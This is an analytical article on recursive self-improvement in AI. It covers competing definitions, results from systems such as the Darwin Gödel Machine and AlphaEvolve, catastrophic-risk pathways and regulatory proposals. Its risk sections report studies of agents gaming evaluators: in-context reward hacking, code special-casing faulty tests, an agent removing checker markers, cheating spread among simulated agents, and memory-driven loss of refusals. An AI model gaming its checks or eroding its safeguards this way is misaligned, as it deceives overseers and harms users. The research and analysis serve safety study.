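*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. His original meaning was much narrower than most current ones. In 2008 he described an AI that changes the algorithm it thinks with, which he compared to "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Human brains, which were designed by natural selection, can learn a great deal but can't redesign themselves. The AI he had in mind would be able to, and he expected very rapid progress to follow.

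None of the loops around a frozen model fits this description. STOP rewrites its own source code, but that code is a short program that calls GPT-4, which does nearly all of the reasoning and which STOP cannot modify. The full loop from Wu and colleagues does change the model's weights, but by ordinary training, without any understanding of which weights do what. Language models have no special insight into their own weights, so when an AI system improves a model today, it works much as a human engineer would, by adjusting the data, settings and tests and seeing what happens.

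Some writers therefore distinguish introspective RSI, in which a system observes and changes its own thinking, from extrospective RSI, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and apply it to other models or to later versions of themselves. They worry that people apply expectations formed about one to the other. A mind that could edit itself directly would not have to wait for a training run, and it would be harder for outsiders to monitor because the research would happen inside the system being studied. One reply is that the boundary could blur, because researchers are developing tools that trace what happens inside a network, and a model could one day use them on a running copy of itself.

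A related division separates improvements to scaffolding (the harness), to research and development, and to the model's internals. Harness improvement already happens, and on this view the main obstacles to it are engineering and integration. Automated research is slower because it needs computing power, data, new ideas and time for testing. Deliberate redesign of a model's internals remains speculative. One critic pointed out that the obstacles listed for research also apply to harnesses, and Weco's long search for a few accepted rewrites supports this. Another objected that any of these processes can stall if the system adds patches and workarounds faster than it adds ability, because each new round then has more to manage. Recuris is an early example of this accumulation, since it added skills but deleted none, though it does not yet show the resulting harm.

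*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, an online discussion, separates an "easy" form from a "hard" one. In the easy form, AI researchers replace human ones and build better successors, as if GPT-5 were to train GPT-6 from scratch. In the hard form, an AI gives itself a new architecture while keeping all its memories and goals. One participant replied that the two forms lie on a continuum, since a coding tool that writes much of its own next version is already partly improving itself. Another asked how a "new version of itself" differs from a successor, and was told that the new version keeps everything the old one had stored, while a successor starts afresh.

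Harness editing with a frozen model meets that standard's condition about continuity, which seemed the harder one, because the weights carry over exactly, along with everything the model learned in training. This is more continuity than any retraining preserves. But it fails the condition about redesign, because the architecture stays the same too.

Salvaggio argues more generally that what counts as the "self" depends on where people draw the boundary of the system. AlphaEvolve, for example, found faster code for training Gemini, the model it runs on. This improved Google's overall process for developing AI but nothing in the search program, so it is self-improvement only if the "self" includes that whole process and its several thousand engineers. By that definition, the computer industry has also been improving itself for decades, because each generation of chips has helped engineers design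 the next.

Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop can keep improving. He compares it to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise. AI agents are usually copies of one model, so their ideas tend to converge, and he argues that continued improvement needs a source of variety. He cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

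The comparison fits loops that receive nothing from outside, such as the chains of refinements that get stuck in attractors. It fits less well where the evaluator supplies new information. A failed test can give the next round information that no copy of the model had, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is designed to preserve variety. How well the comparison fits depends on the quality of the signal entering the loop, so it will differ from system to system.

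### What has to improve?

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version "of itself or of its own outputs", where some evaluator defines "better". Including outputs makes the definition broad enough to cover almost everything. A system can improve an output without improving itself, just as a student can correct an essay without getting better at writing the next one.

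*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) rejects this wider sense, arguing that neither merely retrying a task nor getting a higher final score counts as self-improvement. It describes a model, called the author, that writes a package of skills for an embodied agent and then repairs the package after seeing how it performed. The recursion is "over the artifact, not over the author", meaning that the package improves while the author's weights, prompts and tools stay the same. The paper still calls this recursive self-improvement, but leaves improving the author to future work.

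It also separates three things the system does in each round: it keeps the best version so far, starts the next version from the previous one, and reads a report on how the previous version did. Keeping the best of ten versions would raise the score even if each one started from scratch, as in best-of-n. To claim that the versions build on one another, researchers therefore have to compare the full process, on held-out tasks, with variants that don't start from the previous version or don't read the report.

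Definitions also differ on whether improvement has to occur. Pu and colleagues define RSI as a process "with the aim of" sustained gains, so a process that fails can still qualify. Luo and colleagues require a measured gain. STOP had the same recursive structure with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4, but its improvers got worse with GPT-3.5, so that version would fit only the first definition.

In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent first revised its own harness, which raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0%. The revised agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, and accuracy rose to 88.0%. The updated system carried out the second step, as the narrow definitions require. But the agent might have done that step equally well with the original harness, and only a run using that harness could show whether the revision helped. *RSI-Env* also found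 that stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results, so it would be unsafe to assume that a better agent trains models better.

The same question applies to Wu and colleagues' full loop. For the 4B model, the table breaks down their comparison of references from the improving model with references from the original model.

| Training references | AIME 2026, first attempt | AIME 2026, eleventh | HMMT 2026, first attempt | HMMT 2026, eleventh |
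|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65.00% | 76.67% | 42.68% | 50.51% |
| From the original model | 70.83% | 74.44% | 42.93% | 47.73% |
| From the improving model | 72.50% | 83.33% | 46.72% | 51.52% |

Improving the references gave better results in every column, so what the model gained in one round helped it in the next. Wu and colleagues also say that the trained model refines its answers more effectively, but their evidence for this is mixed. On AIME 2026, ten refinements removed a third of the untrained model's wrong answers and 39% of the trained model's. On HMMT 2026, they removed 14% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 9% of the trained model's.

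The comparison also doesn't show whether the model became a better improver, because the same model writes the references and learns from them. Experimenters could separate these roles by training fresh copies of the original model, some on its own references and some on references from the trained model. Even a clear difference might show only that a model that is better at mathematics writes better worked solutions. Luo and colleagues classify this general pattern as self-training, in which each round generates data that helps the next, while the method for generating and using the data stays fixed.

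### Six systems

The table applies the main definitions to six systems. Niu and colleagues gave the verdicts on AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine in their column. The rest follow from applying each definition to the published results.

| System | Broad use: does output feed back? | Niu and colleagues: is the next improvement made differently? | Chen and colleagues: do the criteria change, with no fixed outside standard? | Luo and colleagues: is there evidence of a better improver? | Han and colleagues: level |
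|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | No | No | No | L0 |
| Learned decoding controller | Yes | No | No | No | L1 |
| In-Context RSI | Yes | No | No | No | L0 |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | No | No | No | L1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | No | Some | L2 |
| Full loop from Wu and colleagues | Yes | Arguably | In part | Mixed | L1 or L2 |

Best-of-n fails even the broad test because it generates its answers independently and uses the score only to choose which one the user sees. The decoding controller reaches L1 because the trained network persists and scored higher on articles outside its training set. The controller also writes the summaries used in the next step of its training, but most reinforcement learning systems generate their own training data, and its training algorithm never changes.

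In-Context RSI does not fit neatly into Chen and colleagues' scheme. It has no external evaluator, so it does not match their description of bounded refinement. But any standard the model applies when it rereads a solution is in its frozen weights, so that standard cannot change either.

The bottom two rows lead to opposite conclusions about which system comes closer to RSI. By the question that Niu and colleagues ask, the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because its agents edit the code they will use to make later edits, while Wu and colleagues' loop keeps the same training recipe throughout. By Chen and colleagues' criterion, Wu and colleagues' loop comes closer, because it uses no correct answers and takes its training references from a model that keeps changing, while the Darwin Gödel Machine is scored on the same human-made benchmarks throughout.

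Yet the Wu loop isn't fully open-ended, because its teacher is a frozen copy of the original model and its training objective is fixed. Under the assumptions of the compression theorem, it should converge to the accuracy that the original model could reach by refining forever, whereas Chen and colleagues expect a loop without an outside anchor to diverge.

A column for Yudkowsky's original meaning would read "no" all the way down.

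### Disputes that an experiment could settle

Much of this disagreement is about what to call "recursive self-improvement". Bhardwaj and colleagues do not claim long-term self-modification, so Niu and colleagues could accept every result in the Bhardwaj paper and still not apply the term to its controller. Further experiments on the controller would not resolve this disagreement, and they don't need to. The same is true for *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, which specifies exactly which part of its system stays fixed.

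Whether to use the term "recursive self-improvement" matters when someone bases a prediction on it. Yudkowsky expected very rapid progress from a machine that understands and rewrites its own thinking. His argument gives no reason to expect the same from a network that sets the sampling temperature, whatever its designers call it. Conversely, the modest gains of a decoding controller are poor evidence about what automated AI research will achieve.

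Other disagreements are about facts. Niu and colleagues count an agent that edits its successors as a step towards RSI. The value of that step depends on whether agents that perform better on their tasks also make better edits. The 11-point difference in the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests they do, but the Huxley–Gödel Machine's developers found that an agent's own score predicts its descendants' performance poorly. Repeated runs with a fixed-improver control would show how large the benefit is and how much it varies.

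Researchers also don't know whether a fixed evaluator limits improvement as much as the word "bounded" implies. A benchmark that the best agents have nearly solved should leave little room for improvement, while a proof checker with a supply of unsolved problems should leave much more. Researchers could measure this by running the same loop against both kinds of evaluator and recording when performance on held-out tasks stops improving in each case.

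## What does it change about catastrophic risk?

Whether a loop counts as recursive self-improvement and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* limits its most serious category to human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The paper considers how an AI system acting on its own could cause such an outcome through a combination of capability, autonomy, outside access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. It also warns that evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for the whole sequence.

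A small network that sets the temperature for summaries adds almost nothing to any of these conditions. A harness with saved skills, tools and memory can add capability and persistence, which could affect catastrophic risk in three ways. The system may become more capable after its developers have tested it. The loop may learn to satisfy its evaluator in ways people did not want. Better agents may also speed up AI research, so more powerful models arrive sooner.

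### Capability that appears after the test

A safety test measures what a model does with particular prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. After release, people can change all of these without modifying the weights.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who make ten attempts have a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who can reliably check the results could make 200 attempts and have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked.

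Changes to the harness can add more. Pu and colleagues describe SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits, at a cost of about $7,000. Some of that peak may be luck, because it is the best of several scores on a small test. But recent models also gain from harness changes, as Claude Opus 5 did on customer-service tasks when given Recuris's memory.

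Falling costs have a similar effect without any new invention. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 20 attempts today will pay for 1,280 in three years. Some of the savings probably come from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, which would not help someone who keeps using the old one. If only hardware improved, at 1.5-fold a year, the same budget would pay for about 67 attempts.

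These gains were measured in programming and customer service, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Pu and colleagues report that evolving agent programs can lose their advantage over simple search when both receive similar feedback and computation. This finding undermines the claim that the programs have become better at searching. It is less reassuring about safety, because an attacker can benefit as much from extra attempts as from a better program.

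Some of the gain may also be in reliability rather than the range of tasks a system can do. In experiments that Pu and colleagues cite, an optimised harness could beat a larger model when each had one attempt but lose to it when each had many. Reliability still matters for long tasks. A system with an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task finishes the whole task 11% of the time, compared with 60% if the chance per step is 95%.

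Not every model can improve its own harness. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tried to run Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, on several models. Three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits, so the paper used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model might still benefit from a harness that a stronger one wrote.

Testers can close much of the gap by testing the whole system. Pu and colleagues recommend evaluating each accepted update in the configuration that people will use, including its memory, tool policies and workflows. The result applies only to that configuration. If an agent rewrites its memory every day, last month's test covered an earlier version of the system, although the differences may be trivial.

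### Scores that rise while the work gets worse

Best-of-n can pick an overrated answer by chance. A loop that puts scores back into the prompt adds another problem, because each round gives the model information about what the evaluator rewards. If the model uses that information to exploit faulty feedback, with no change to its weights, researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in essay editing in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One language model edited an essay over several rounds, while another gave comments and ratings in place of a human reader. The ratings rose, but human judgments of quality stayed level or fell. The risk is greater when the same underlying model writes and grades, because both roles share its weaknesses. The severity of the reward hacking also depended on the model's size and on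 whether the writer and grader shared context.

Newer models still have the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which some of the tests were wrong. The models could revise their own code but not the tests. For example, if a task asks for the square of a number and a faulty test expects 10 for an input of 3, a model can pass by adding a special case for 3. *COBALT* found a considerable number of such hacks even in the latest models it tested.

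The problem can get worse when the evaluator changes along with the system. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which skills and their evaluator evolved together. Once the experimenters removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one measure of report quality almost always gave a pass.

A trick can also spread between agents. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Several agents reported the cheating, and one proposed a fix to the organisers. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before any person had read the complaints.

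An overrated essay or a program that special-cases its tests does limited harm. The risk is greater when the evaluator is a safeguard, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that a checker relied on. A loop that keeps whatever passes its safety check could then accumulate harmful changes while its record showed no failures. However, these experiments used evaluators with known faults. An independent test hidden from the loop would leave much less to exploit.

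### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

Safety can decline even when the evaluator correctly measures whether a task is complete. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested several agents before and after they changed their own memory, tools or workflow, and called the harmful changes "misevolution".

In the experiment on memory, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies it had used. The experimenters then asked it to write harmful programs, with these strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that met the benchmark's standard for a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

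Changing a model's workflow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to optimise the steps that a Qwen model followed when it wrote code. After 20 rounds, refusals of harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow looked harmless. The model wrote three solutions, and another step combined them or chose one. But that step tended to select detailed answers, and in one case it selected working malicious code over a version that only printed a message.

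The tools that agents created were another source of risk. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could create a tool for an innocent job and then reuse it where security mattered. For instance, a tool that unpacks archives might later be given an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. That figure does not show how much of the harm came from reuse, because an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might also have written an insecure one.

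Past ratings can mislead an agent too. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. With these histories in memory, seven leading models acted against the interests of users or businesses in an average of 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. One medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the 71.8% measures how the models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would acquire it.

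In a separate customer service simulation, the agent built its own history. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is a single run with few test questions, but it shows that an agent can behave safely for a long time and then become unsafe after one bad lesson. When Shao and colleagues trained models on their own data instead, safety declined more gradually.

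In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether harmless experience alone could cause the decline. They tested seven frozen models whose memories came only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated household chores. When the memories came from a fixed set of tasks, agents carried out a larger share of harmful requests in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

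A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out before they had any memories, after they had built up memories during use, and with the longer instructions in place of memories.

| Model | Web: before | Web: memories | Web: longer prompt | Household: before | Household: memories | Household: longer prompt |
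|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Memories raised the rate by an average of 12.2 points on web tasks and 6.5 on household tasks. The longer prompt raised it by 1.4 points on web tasks and slightly lowered it on household tasks, so the content of the memories must explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to memories that describe how to complete tasks but contain no examples of when to stop. In another test, with GPT-4o, retrieving more memories at a time made the agent less safe, although each memory was harmless.

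Part of the decline comes from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which memory had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. On household tasks, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened because the memories helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. Before that, the agent had failed at the harmful task but had not necessarily refused it. Such an agent was safe only because it was incompetent, so almost any improvement could make it unsafe.

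Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced unsafe actions, but they also made agents refuse harmless requests, so adding refusals to memory doesn't solve the problem by itself.

*SEABench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a larger test of three models and three kinds of change. Evolved agents completed more tasks than unevolved agents in all but one combination of model and change. They also had safety failures in 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435), compared with 24% (833) for unevolved agents. The benchmark uses situations designed to provoke failures, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

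The same kind of loop can make agents safer if safety is part of the score. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) evolved a harness to resist prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. It also evolved the attacks to expose weaknesses in the latest version of the harness. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. On another benchmark, with a smaller Qwen model, the rate fell only from 82.6% to 62.0%. Frozen-weight loops therefore do not inherently erode safety, but builders have no reason to expect safety to survive in a loop that scores only task completion.

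### From one task to a research programme

A loop around a frozen model usually levels off within a single task, as In-Context RSI does. Research can get past this limit by producing a new model with a higher limit. If the new model also does research faster, the gains could compound.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, explain what compounding could mean. If capability x grows in proportion to its current level, then dx/dt = kx, and each doubling takes the same time. If greater capability also raises the growth rate, growth may be hyperbolic. A simple case is

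dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. The formula reaches infinity after two years. No real system can do that. Genewein and colleagues note that various limits usually slow such growth long before then, which produces an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows where AI research would begin to slow.

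Known contributions from frozen-weight loops are small compared with existing trends. AlphaEvolve's faster code shortened Gemini's training time by about 1%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A 1% gain like AlphaEvolve's therefore equals about 38 hours of growth at that rate.

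Many small discoveries could still add up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, and say that most of this growth comes from incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. About 110 gains of 1% would compound to a threefold improvement. A loop that found one every three or four days could match the current rate by itself, if the gains did not overlap and the loop did not run out of things to improve.

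The best evidence of faster research comes from a study of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. According to Salvaggio's summary of the report, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the acceleration can be divided that simply, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of twice that rate.

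Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) also points out that Anthropic was about to go public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. The writer still believes that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way.

Very little of this evidence concerns loops that leave the weights unchanged. Invertedpassion describes reinforcement learning on simulated work. Companies hire experts to design realistic tasks with criteria for success, and laboratories train models on thousands of these tasks. AI agents speed up the task design and other parts of the process, but the result is a model with new weights. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) likewise reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely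 automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments.

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it writes code or runs experiments for the next model, so a better harness could speed up that model's training. The published figures do not isolate the harness's contribution. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude Code's success on open-ended coding problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic released new models during those months, so the rise reflects new weights as well as any changes to the harness.

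More direct evidence is weaker. In Weco's ignition test, an improved research agent was no better at producing successors than an agent built by engineers. Even a much better harness would speed up only the software work, while training runs and other steps would take as long as before. If software takes 40% of a project's time, making it three times as fast would make the whole project about 1.4 times as fast, and making it instant would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

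Small gains could still matter if companies are racing. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing a better one, which does the same in turn. He argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for predicting where this would lead, and he uses a game between two parties who face the same choice to analyse the decision to start it. Most frozen-weight loops fall outside his definition, but a company could use one to move closer to the process he describes.

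### Switching off and cleaning up

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an off switch as a safety advantage. It works for their controller, because turning the controller off returns the language model to a fixed temperature. A harness with months of saved skills is harder to clean up, because the operator has to notice the problem and decide what to delete.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents that used a benchmark poisoned with tasks involving self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. To solve these tasks, the system saved an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for benign tasks. Further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction, presumably because insecure code can still work and score well.

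Zhao and colleagues also found that the agents became less safe early on and did not recover on their own. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Deleting all the memories would also remove everything useful the agents had learned.

Milder fixes have recovered only part of the drop in refusals. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules and to decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the original drop. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter of the drop in that case.

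Damage from retraining may be no easier to repair. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself. With frozen weights, the operator can at least return to the complete system they already know, if someone has also kept the original harness.

Auditing has similar strengths and limits. The instruction to skip certificate checks would alarm any competent reviewer, but AFlow's workflow would not, because its harm appeared only when it ran. Automated tests help, but Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a coding project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of edits that changed an agent's behaviour. Tests designed to detect such changes rejected 59.9%, but also wrongly rejected 4.0% of harmless edits.

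Saved improvements can also move between systems. *SHE* (2026) evolved a safety harness with DeepSeek-V3.2 over 20 rounds and applied it unchanged to three other models. As with Recuris's memory, this portability means a good repair can spread quickly, but so could an insecure skill. Once other people have copied a file, the original operator cannot withdraw it by switching off one machine.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an off switch may also help little if people depend on the system or do not detect the problem in time. The organisers of the simulated conference could have stopped it, but they did not read the complaints in time.

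These faults persisted because no test selected against them or because nobody was looking. None involved a system that resisted correction, so for now they are ordinary engineering failures, though they would be more serious in a system with access to important infrastructure.

### What the rules measure

Rules based on training are likely to miss changes to a controller. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A rewritten prompt or a new set of skills uses no training computation, and a small controller network uses a negligible amount. However, the test determines who counts as a provider of a modified model, not what the original developer must evaluate.

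AI companies' policies depend more on what a model can do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's concern about models that could accelerate AI progress and so help people obtain other powerful models unsafely. A capability threshold like this can account for a better harness, but only if the company tests the model with the harness and repeats the tests when the harness changes.

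Outsiders may find it hard to check whether that happens. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI's framework does not define the safeguards required at its highest threshold. The post suggests a threshold based on research output, such as work equivalent to a conference paper that would take a good researcher about two months. This would cover harness improvements because it measures the work regardless of how the system became able to do it.

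Anthropic has also restricted what its models will help with. Willison (2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes measures that make Claude less effective at frontier model development. The report's examples are pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design, which all concern building or training models. A request to improve an agent's prompts or memory does not resemble any of them.

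Some proposals target the self-improvement loop itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* mentions a red line, supported by an international group of scientists, under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval. Taken literally, the rule would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine and perhaps any agent that saves a useful note. A rule that broad would be hard to enforce unless it defined which improvements matter.

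In *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The institute expects self-improvement to come from tools and coordinated agents as well as better models. In its project description, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, it promises thresholds and escalation procedures for systems that can modify their own behaviour, wording that would include frozen-weight loops.

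The institute's work on loss of control also covers changes outside the weights. *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists systems that rewrite their own prompts to preserve their goals, as well as gradual loss of alignment during deployment. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to distinguish routine development from true self-improvement in practice, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

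Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on recursive self-improvement and its regulation, proposes a more detailed scheme with five tiers. It criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for focusing on model capability and catastrophic risk without controlling the separate parts of the loop. The last column applies the tiers to familiar cases.

| Tier | What the system does | Main requirement | Possible example |
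|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits | A model that writes one function |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs | AlphaEvolve |
| 3 | Proposes ideas and changes its own structure | Limited resources and permissions; outside testing | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits | A largely automated laboratory |
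| 5 | Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | No unsupervised development; international assessment | None yet |

The tiers do not depend on whether weights change, so a harness that rewrites itself would face stricter rules than a fixed search. The article would also stop one system from controlling every part of its own loop, including evaluation. This addresses the danger that an agent learns to pass its own checks. Humans would have to approve every major change before deployment. For an agent that revises its memory after each task, regulators would have to decide which revisions count as major, and the refund that changed the customer-service agent's behaviour would probably have looked minor at the time.
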